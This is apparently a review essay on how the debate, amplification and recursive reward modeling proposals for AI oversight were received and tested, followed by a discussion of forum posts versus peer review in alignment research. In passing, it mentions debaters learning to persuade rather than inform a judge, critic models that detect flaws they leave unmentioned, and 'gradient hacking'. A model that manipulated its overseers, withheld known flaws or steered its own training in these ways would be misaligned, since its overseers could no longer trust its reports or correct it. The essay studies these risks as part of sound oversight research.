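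Researchers cite the papers for two main reasons. Some treat them as plans for building safe advanced AI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger of MIRI calls amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling "major contenders". Seven of his 11 plans are versions of them, with five using amplification, one using debate and one using recursive reward modeling. Hubinger combines each with a separate way of checking what the model has learned. He thought most earlier writers had asked whether the training objective was good but paid too little attention to whether the trained model would pursue it.

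Researchers who study human feedback cite the papers for a more practical purpose, as proposals for using AI systems to help people judge the output of other AI systems. Jain and colleagues call this aim "amplified oversight" rather than the more common "scalable oversight", because the latter can also mean checking a very large number of outputs, even if each one is easy to check.

### How did the laboratories announce them?

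When OpenAI announced debate, it also released the website for the cat-or-dog game, so anyone with two friends could try the idea that day. In the announcement, Irving and colleagues wrote that most of the paper analysed debate as a concept and that the experiments were "quite preliminary". They also explained that debate provides a training signal for complex goals but doesn't ensure that a model will keep pursuing those goals in unfamiliar situations or when someone feeds it deliberately misleading input. Agents that learn to debate also need more computation than agents that learn to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might outcompete them. But debate might be useful even for systems that people can already supervise, by reducing the feedback needed to teach a goal.

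OpenAI presented amplification in October at an even earlier stage, because it thought the idea could prove to be "a scalable approach to AI safety". It said it was scaling up amplification, debate and its earlier work on human feedback to more realistic problems, and invited interested readers to apply for a job.

DeepMind put more emphasis on what agents could already do. Its announcement, which Vika shared on LessWrong, lists agents that had learned to do a backflip, arrange objects into shapes and play Atari games from human feedback or examples. DeepMind presents recursion as a long-term extension for tasks that people can't evaluate directly. A reinforcement learning researcher could therefore be interested in the proposal without first accepting any argument about superhuman AI.

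### The first academic reactions

MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* covered the announcement of debate and quoted three academics. One of them, Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, thought the work was at an early stage but promising. Another, Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University, found it "very interesting and potentially useful" but saw a possible contradiction. To debate values in a way that a person can follow, the AI systems may already need the good understanding of human values that the method was partly meant to give them.

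Procaccia's objection is less damaging if debaters can learn what people care about during training by seeing which arguments win. But debaters trained this way learn what persuades a judge, which may differ from what the judge values.

Iyad Rahwan of the MIT Media Lab worried that two AI systems might argue in circles. He also pointed out that nobody had yet worked out how to automate argument in ordinary language. This was a serious obstacle in 2018, and it was why OpenAI's programs revealed pixels instead of making arguments. Language models removed this obstacle within about five years.

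Beth Barnes, then at the University of Cambridge, gave a seminar on Irving and colleagues' debate proposal in the university's engineering department six days after the announcement. Christiano and colleagues' amplification paper seems to have taken longer to reach a classroom, though earlier sessions may have gone unrecorded. In November 2019, Michal Malyska and Shawn Unger presented it in a University of Toronto course, using its example of comparing two transit systems.

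### Wei Dai's review

A long comment by Wei Dai on LessWrong is the closest thing to a peer review of the debate paper. He called the idea very creative and liked the paper's comparison with complexity classes and its long list of reasons to worry. He thought debate was about as difficult as amplification and would face many of the same problems.

Dai noticed a conflict between the paper's theory and its safety advice. In the theory, debaters can make longer statements when the question is longer, but the paper also recommends short statements to make it harder for a debater to manipulate the judge. If statements stay short, longer questions need more turns. Dai thought a debate over a question about a whole novel or a large program might need an impractical number of turns.

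If debates are kept short, debaters proposing software may not have room to explain a good design. They will then compete on qualities that are easy to argue about, such as size and speed, even if the judge cares more about the design. Irving agreed that debate would favour answers that short arguments can settle. He added that this could also be called a preference for answers people can be confident in, and that it was too early to know which description was more accurate.

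Dai also found a problem with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. The paper suggested that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack only overconfident claims. Suppose Alice states 20 confidence levels and is overconfident about as often as she is underconfident. Bob can pick ten of them, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one that looks most overconfident. Alice may lose even though her confidence was right on average. A co-author, almost certainly Christiano, was fairly optimistic that some change to the rules could fix this.

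Another exchange was about how debate differs from amplification. Dai gave the example of designing a strong code, where one subtask is trying to break each candidate. He thought that in amplification the overseer would have to know how to break codes, whereas a judge in a debate would only have to recognise a successful attack. The co-author disagreed, because the overseer can also use trial and error. The overseer asks the model for two solutions, generates a third at random, and keeps the best of the three. But like reinforcement learning, this can select solutions that score well for bad reasons.

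The co-author also told Dai that he was "not sold on debate" as a defence against manipulation. Dai asked whether the paper was more optimistic than the co-author himself, who replied that its wording on this point was a compromise between the authors, though close to his own view. He believed short statements would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, summarized a report by Vaniver, a LessWrong user who had played several debates on OpenAI's website. Vaniver came away more optimistic, but worried that the method worked only because the examples were so simple.

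The other two papers got less detailed responses. The LessWrong copy of the amplification paper's abstract has one comment, from a reader who thought the graphs contradicted the number of training examples given in the text. In his first reaction to the reward modeling paper, Dai was glad that more people would work on something like Christiano's agenda, but disappointed that DeepMind apparently didn't have a more promising approach, or at least one that might succeed if Christiano's failed.

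### A formal model of honest debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) was the first detailed theoretical study to follow the debate paper, and it came from outside OpenAI. Kovařík and Carey both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kovařík also worked at the Czech Technical University. They wrote that researchers had begun testing debate but had mostly neglected its theory.

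"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" measures a debate by its error, the distance between the winning answer and the truth when both sides play as well as possible. It calculates this error for a simplified game called feature debate, which is based on the experiment with handwritten digits. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, much like the pixels of an image. Both debaters know all the values, and each gives a numerical answer to a question. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N, and the judge updates a belief about the answer. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

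If the answer depends on at most N features, debate always leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With fewer turns, a debater can win by wasting time.

For example, suppose ten lamps are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Someone who has checked nine lamps still has a 50% chance of being right, because the last lamp decides the answer. If each debater has ten turns, an honest debater can reveal every lamp. If each has five, a debater who answers "50%" can spend all of them on irrelevant features. The judge then sees at most five lamps and still believes 50%, so the correct answer loses.

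Kovařík and Carey also prove that the second player in a feature debate never does worse than the first, and may do better. This fits the digit experiment, in which the honest player won more often when the liar moved first. But the judge in their model weighs all evidence perfectly, and the debaters can't lie about a feature, since the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The model therefore shows how debate can fail even with an unbiased judge and no false statements, but it leaves out the weaknesses of human judgment that worried Irving and his co-authors most.

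### Summaries of whole books

In 2021, OpenAI published the most ambitious early test of decomposition on an ordinary task, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Wu and colleagues, including Christiano and Leike, trained language models to summarize entire books. The system cuts a book into passages, summarizes each one, and then summarizes groups of summaries until one summary covers the whole book.

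People supplied example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and a reward model learned from their comparisons. A person judging a summary near the top of the tree had to read only the shorter summaries below it. This method resembles the fantasy novel example in the reward modeling paper.

Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, but they simplified both considerably. A fixed procedure divided the text, so no person or model had to choose the subquestions. They also did not distill the whole process into a single fast model, so the finished system still went through every level of summarization for each new book.

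The summaries were usually sensible, but only about 5% were as good as ones written by people. The result showed that human feedback on small pieces can train a model to do a long task reasonably well. It also gave some support to Dai's worry about translating in fragments, because many of the summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

### Critiques written by models

A year later, OpenAI researchers tested the idea of AI assistants more directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). The lead author, William Saunders, was a winner of Christiano's 2018 prize, and Leike was again a co-author. The team trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. These critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them.

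This setup resembles both a single level of recursive reward modeling and the opening of a debate. But the critics learned by copying human-written critiques and had no opponent to beat. The researchers also didn't use the assisted judgments to train a stronger model, which would have been the recursive step. They found signs that even large models could detect flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques, which would be a problem for either proposal.

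*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a later OpenAI paper, groups both studies with work that examined how people supervise current models but did not address the main difficulties of supervising superhuman ones. This criticism is reasonable, since a person with enough time can read a book and check its summary. But such checks also made the studies possible, because they let researchers find out whether the assisted judgments were right.

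Later critic models were more capable, but that didn't always help the people using them. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model McAleese and others built in 2024 to find errors in code, did better than individual people. But people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Debate at ICML 2024

Debate reached ICML in 2024 with two different papers. The one by Khan and colleagues won a best paper award. Its debaters argued about a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues kept the two opposing debaters and the weaker judge from the 2018 paper, but assigned each debater an answer to defend. They also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the best one, instead of training them through self-play.

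The other paper, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, started from the complexity theory and changed the rules to suit noisy human judges and honest debaters with limited computing power. According to their conference slides, if solving a problem directly takes T steps, arguing honestly for the answer takes on the order of T log T steps. For a million-step problem, that is roughly 20 times as much work, ignoring constant factors.

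### Has anyone tested amplification on a realistic task?

Jain and colleagues wrote that iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling were among the techniques proposed "but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". They cited neither the book summaries nor the 2022 critiques. Summarizing a novel is a realistic task, and Wu and colleagues connected their method to both proposals, so the statement is too strong if it covers partial versions. It is more accurate for the complete schemes, because neither study had a person choose how to divide the task or used a series of increasingly capable models in which each helped to supervise the next.

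Jain and colleagues' own experiment is another partial test. They trained a version of Google's Gemini model to check facts. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
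| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's search results and quotations shown to the people | 91.3% |

The AI had low confidence on 280 sentences. It got 60.5% of these right, while people got 71.3% right. So although the AI was better overall, people could still improve the result if someone knew when to ask them.

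The benefit of assistance didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. Showing search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. Recursive reward modeling depends on assistants helping at every level, so these results suggest that developers would have to keep testing whether the assistants still help. The experiment covers only one level, because the researchers measured the accuracy of the ratings and didn't use them to train a more capable model.

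### Why did debate attract more research?

The best-documented explanation is that a few researchers kept working on debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a language researcher at New York University and Anthropic, said that his debate agenda grew especially out of the 2018 paper. He co-wrote both 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues, the 2023 paper by Michael and colleagues, and the 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues, so much of the early experimental work came from overlapping teams.

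Irving also helped write much of the later theory. According to Barnes and colleagues, he and Christiano were among the four main researchers on OpenAI's 2019 study of debate with people.

The other two proposals had less continuous support under their original names. Christiano moved on from amplification to related methods. He said he didn't rely on recursive reward modeling because it lets an agent take actions that nobody could have recognised as good beforehand, as long as the results look good, so weaker agents have to keep a stronger one under control. He thought recursive reward modeling might well work until long after AI had transformed the world, but he preferred to look for methods with no known cases in which they would fail. He described this as his own choice of research method and acknowledged that most people cared more about whether an algorithm worked in practice.

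Debate was also easier to test, which probably mattered, though none of these researchers gives this as a reason. Two copies of an existing language model can debate without further training, and researchers can simply measure how often the judge is right. Testing the full amplification loop means repeatedly training models on answers that earlier models helped to produce. Recursive reward modeling needs a chain of agents, and Leike had trouble finding a suitable task even for a small experiment. Theorists also had a precise theorem about debate to improve on, and its assumptions were clearly unrealistic. OpenAI's public game may have helped too, but there is little evidence for this beyond Vaniver's report.

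Part of the difference also comes from how studies are labeled. A model that criticizes another model's work could count as one turn of a debate or as an assistant in recursive reward modeling. Leike's example of an agent that points out the largest weakness in a plan fits both. Jain and colleagues list AI critics as a separate approach. If the studies of critics counted towards recursive reward modeling, it would have a much longer experimental record.

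## What does research by blog post gain and lose?

Christiano's critics wrote mostly in comment threads, which few readers of machine learning papers would have seen. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether their work belongs in posts or in papers. They argue mostly from their own experience, though two studies have examined how the field writes and organizes itself.

### How much time do posts save?

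The usual argument for blog posts is speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. He compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years in the rest of the world.

This is a good argument against waiting for peer review, but a weaker one against writing papers, since authors can post preprints straight away. Posts save time mainly because they are quicker to write.

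Issa Rice, who compiled the catalogues of Christiano's discussions, measured how much longer it took to produce a preprint than a forum post. Rice probably spent fewer than 20 hours writing a post on why people work on agent foundations, since most of the thinking came from an earlier project. Turning the post into a preprint took Rice another 89 hours and the co-author, David Manheim, between 20 and 60. The conversion therefore took at least five times as long as writing the post. Manheim thought the extra text, figures and citations were improvements, but he didn't think the same of the more scholarly style or the time they spent adjusting page margins.

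Posts also let people publish ideas they can't yet test. Christiano published his ideas on reliability and security amplification while openly unsure about them. A machine learning conference would probably have wanted results first. Critics could start looking for flaws in the posts straight away.

The disadvantage is that an author may never finish the idea. In the discussion under Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a commenter who writes for both forums and journals warned that it is easy to mistake such work for progress. Peer reviewers might quickly find that the work repeats research the author has never heard of, or that the author hasn't thought it through.

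### Criticism with the replies attached

Christiano's posts illustrate the benefits of public criticism. Readers of Yudkowsky's critique can see where Christiano conceded, and his retraction remains in the thread on his definition of alignment. Journal reviewers, by contrast, usually object in private. A commenter on Krueger's post who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong thought that people therefore shared far more analysis through comment threads in the same amount of time.

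Blog authors don't have to answer comments, and readers don't have to write any. Several posts in Christiano's amplification sequence have none. A post with no comments may be sound, or perhaps nobody read it carefully. A journal editor can find reviewers for a dull but important paper and refuse to publish it until the author responds to them.

The quality of the comments also varies. A commenter on *Review AI alignment posts*, which asked LessWrong users to review alignment work from 2021, thought that forum comments rarely dealt well with details. They added that typical commenters didn't know enough to judge the details of a machine learning paper. Wei Dai's comments on the debate paper are a clear exception.

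Some of the most expert criticism never reaches the forum. Rohin Shah said in the same discussion that the research he was more optimistic about usually appeared in papers, and that he sent his feedback directly to the authors. He said that making that feedback public might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard.

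Posts are also an imperfect record of how people changed their minds. Christiano revised some of his without dating the changes, so a reader may not be seeing the text that earlier commenters were answering. This freedom to revise also made it easy for his terms to shift, since no editor asked him to use one name consistently.

### Who writes the posts, and who reads them?

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, compared 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 arXiv papers. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups. To name the groups, the researchers skimmed the texts and looked at who wrote most of them.

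Kirchner and colleagues called one group of articles alignment foundations. These articles tried to find precise concepts for the field, and most were on the forum. The group included most of the field's seminal texts but had little connection to more applied research on agents and language models. It also had the most unequal distribution of articles per researcher. In their forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview* (2022), they concluded that this research "remains insular and pushed by comparatively few researchers".

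Some of this isolation came from the way Kirchner and colleagues collected the data. They had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020, and alignment papers on arXiv at first seemed to be becoming rarer. They suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to recognize alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. With the newly found papers included, the number on arXiv was rising rapidly. These papers also filled some of the gap between foundations and research on agents. The team also warned that posts and papers are formatted differently, which affected how the model grouped them.

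The study is good evidence that theoretical and applied researchers favoured different places to publish. It is weaker evidence on whether this did any harm, because Kirchner and colleagues counted articles without judging whether they were correct or useful.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, are more critical. They examine the field's online forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They argue that overlapping groups interested in existential risk and effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources) have become a single "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, building the community and producing its research reinforce each other.

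They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, finds the forums, and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job at a technology company and spends their spare time reading research on the forums. If many careers follow this path, many of the people who judge a forum post entered the field by reading similar ones. These readers may spot mistakes in an argument quickly and still be slow to doubt an assumption they all share.

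Ahmed and colleagues also point out that members of this community work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. A small readership can therefore have a lot of influence, which makes outside criticism more important. But they are interpreting the community's practices, and their analysis doesn't show that peer-reviewed alignment research is more reliable than research on forums.

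Transformer reports a more specific complaint from academics who study language processing. They said newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, often reinvented existing methods because they didn't engage with academic conferences. Transformer has its own ties to AI safety, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest funders. Christiano's work had less of this problem, since the amplification paper compares its method with Expert Iteration.

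### Should forum researchers write papers?

David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote his post after several conversations with alignment researchers outside universities. They told him they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy to learn. Krueger replied that they were overlooking people they didn't know, who might have valuable expertise. He suggested that funders require work that outsiders can understand.

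Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation. If researchers don't publish, anyone who wants to work on their subject has to come and talk to them, and they face less competition. Several commenters rejected this because the posts are free to read, while many journals charge. One thought it more likely that people exaggerate how much work it takes to write papers because they find it boring. Krueger answered that he was describing the effects of the researchers' behaviour, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

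The best objection came from a researcher who worked on neuroscience and alignment and published only posts. He thought that, for some projects, getting a paper into a conference would halve the useful research or change what people chose to study. He compared alignment researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time improving their models with other specialists. He believed he had reached far more neuroscientists through posts and conversations than he could have through papers. When he contacted researchers whose papers he had read, they sometimes told him he might be the first person outside their own circle, apart from the referees, to have read one in detail.

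The commenter who wrote for both forums and journals replied that this calculation leaves out most of the benefit, which goes to people other than the author. Researchers who weigh the time a paper takes against only their own benefit will therefore write too few. He also thought that this neuroscientist was unusually good at approaching people, and that researchers without a doctorate or a published record would find it harder to get the same attention.

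Others described how forum posts look to outsiders. One commenter had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning. Some said they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't connect the argument to mathematics or code, so they couldn't tell whether it was wrong. Another reader, who worked in mainstream machine learning, agreed that academics often write to impress reviewers, but found many LessWrong posts even harder to understand.

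Formatting a blog post like a paper doesn't always get it onto arXiv. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote a post on "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its examples. He saved it as a PDF and submitted it to arXiv, whose moderators rejected it as a "Blog post". He then paid about $200 to have it professionally formatted, and they rejected that version too, though one of them had apparently liked the research.

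Citing posts has become easier. The 2018 amplification paper cites none of Christiano's blog posts, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites all three 2018 papers alongside several forum posts. One of these is the LessWrong post that introduced the term "gradient hacking", the idea that a model might deliberately influence its own training. A paper can credit a post for an idea this way, but the citation doesn't show that anyone has checked the idea.

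Writing a formal version may also make authors more careful about their claims. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner described how AI agents had developed training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery, in a post on an Anthropic blog titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), on arXiv, appears to report the same study. The arXiv title omits "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-understood failures, which fits the experiments better because they used problems that public benchmarks already measure. This is only one example, and the authors may have changed the title for another reason.

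### What does peer review miss?

Reviewers can catch errors, point out earlier work and make authors explain their work to people who don't share their assumptions. But researchers who want more peer review in alignment also complain about how it works in machine learning. Reviewing is difficult and unpaid, and so many overworked academics now use ChatGPT to do it that the conference ICML has condemned the practice, according to the publication Transformer. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organization FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the most important papers on Twitter before the conference.

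The preference for measurable results is a more serious problem for work like Christiano's. A field that relied only on machine learning conferences might have studied the puzzles and neglected corrigibility and his other reasons for expecting the method to be safe.

Academic publishing can also restrict which subjects people discuss. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the *First Monday* issue on AI and power. They argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Researchers at AI companies also face internal review before their work reaches a journal. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts, and that most of their comments were about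 how the work would look, not whether it was right. Moving a company's posts into papers therefore wouldn't avoid such checks.

### Attempts to review forum posts

Christiano's 2018 prize was an early way of paying for reviews. It attracted detailed objections, but only to one research agenda, and he judged the entries himself.

A few years later, Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, began reviewing posts to find out what peer review for alignment might look like. They asked readers to suggest posts and planned to ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped. They hoped to write guidelines for an official process. Some authors welcomed the chance to have their most confident claims attacked, while one commenter worried that public reviews would upset authors and discourage them from writing.

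The forum still had no official review process when the organizers of LessWrong's annual review asked for help reviewing alignment posts from 2021. In the annual review, users nominate older posts, review them and vote for the best. *Review AI alignment posts* reports that 88 alignment posts were nominated. Its author had heard many people ask for better reviewing but hesitated to create an official process because the field had so few shared standards.

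Shah doubted that reviews would help. He thought reviewers would need better judgment than the authors, and he expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the research was worth doing. Another commenter answered that a reviewer only has to make different mistakes from the author. Shah agreed but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems.

He estimated that he had already spent about six months debating the field's basic disagreements. He thought uncontroversial work could be found only within particular groups, such as the people working on amplification and debate. This makes peer review difficult, because reviewers chosen from one group may easily approve a paper, while reviewers from another may reject its whole approach.

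Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarized posts and papers together, often with his opinion. Readers got an informed assessment without having to follow every thread, but the newsletter depended heavily on one person's time. Shah later tried to revive it, and the revival was brief. Larger surveys such as *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also list posts and papers together, which helps readers find work but can't replace a close reading of each item.

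### A journal between the forum and the conference

*An alignment journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for research that needs closer examination than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference. Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna are on its advisory board. The editors planned to start with theoretical and conceptual work, including scalable oversight. They expected the first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest, and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission.

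The editors plan to pay reviewers, most likely between $500 and $2,000 per paper. *An alignment journal: Features and policies* gives a possible formula of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The editors consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce.

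One reviewer of each accepted paper would also write a "reviewer abstract", which explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. The editors tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, where reviews and abstracts cost about $850 per paper. They had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the wording, but there was little conflict. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' responses. The organizers hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the arrangement, so the trial is weak evidence about the effect of payment.

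This design keeps some of the forum's openness, but the discussion between authors and reviewers would stay confidential. Reviewers would write abstracts only for accepted papers, so a paper's critics might persuade the editors to reject it without other researchers ever learning why. On LessWrong, Dai's exchange with Christiano about the word "wants" is still available to anyone with the same confusion.

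The Unjournal, which arranges evaluations of research outside traditional journals, is considering whether to evaluate a blog post by the philosopher Toby Ord on how well reinforcement learning scales (*Team Discussion*, 2026). Ord's conclusions depend on a chain of calculations from charts with redacted information, so an independent check could be useful even if he never submits the work to a journal. The Unjournal's organizers are also discussing whether to cover more technical AI safety research without duplicating the new alignment journal.

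The alignment journal also has trouble reaching outsiders. One reader told MacKinlay and Riedel that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" made their announcement sound meant only for LessWrong. An editor replied that this was how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. Another reader asked about speculative philosophy, where the author may not yet have a clear position. The editors worried that publishing such work early on could damage the journal's reputation in technical fields, so they would probably accept a theorem about debate more readily than an essay like Christiano's on corrigibility.
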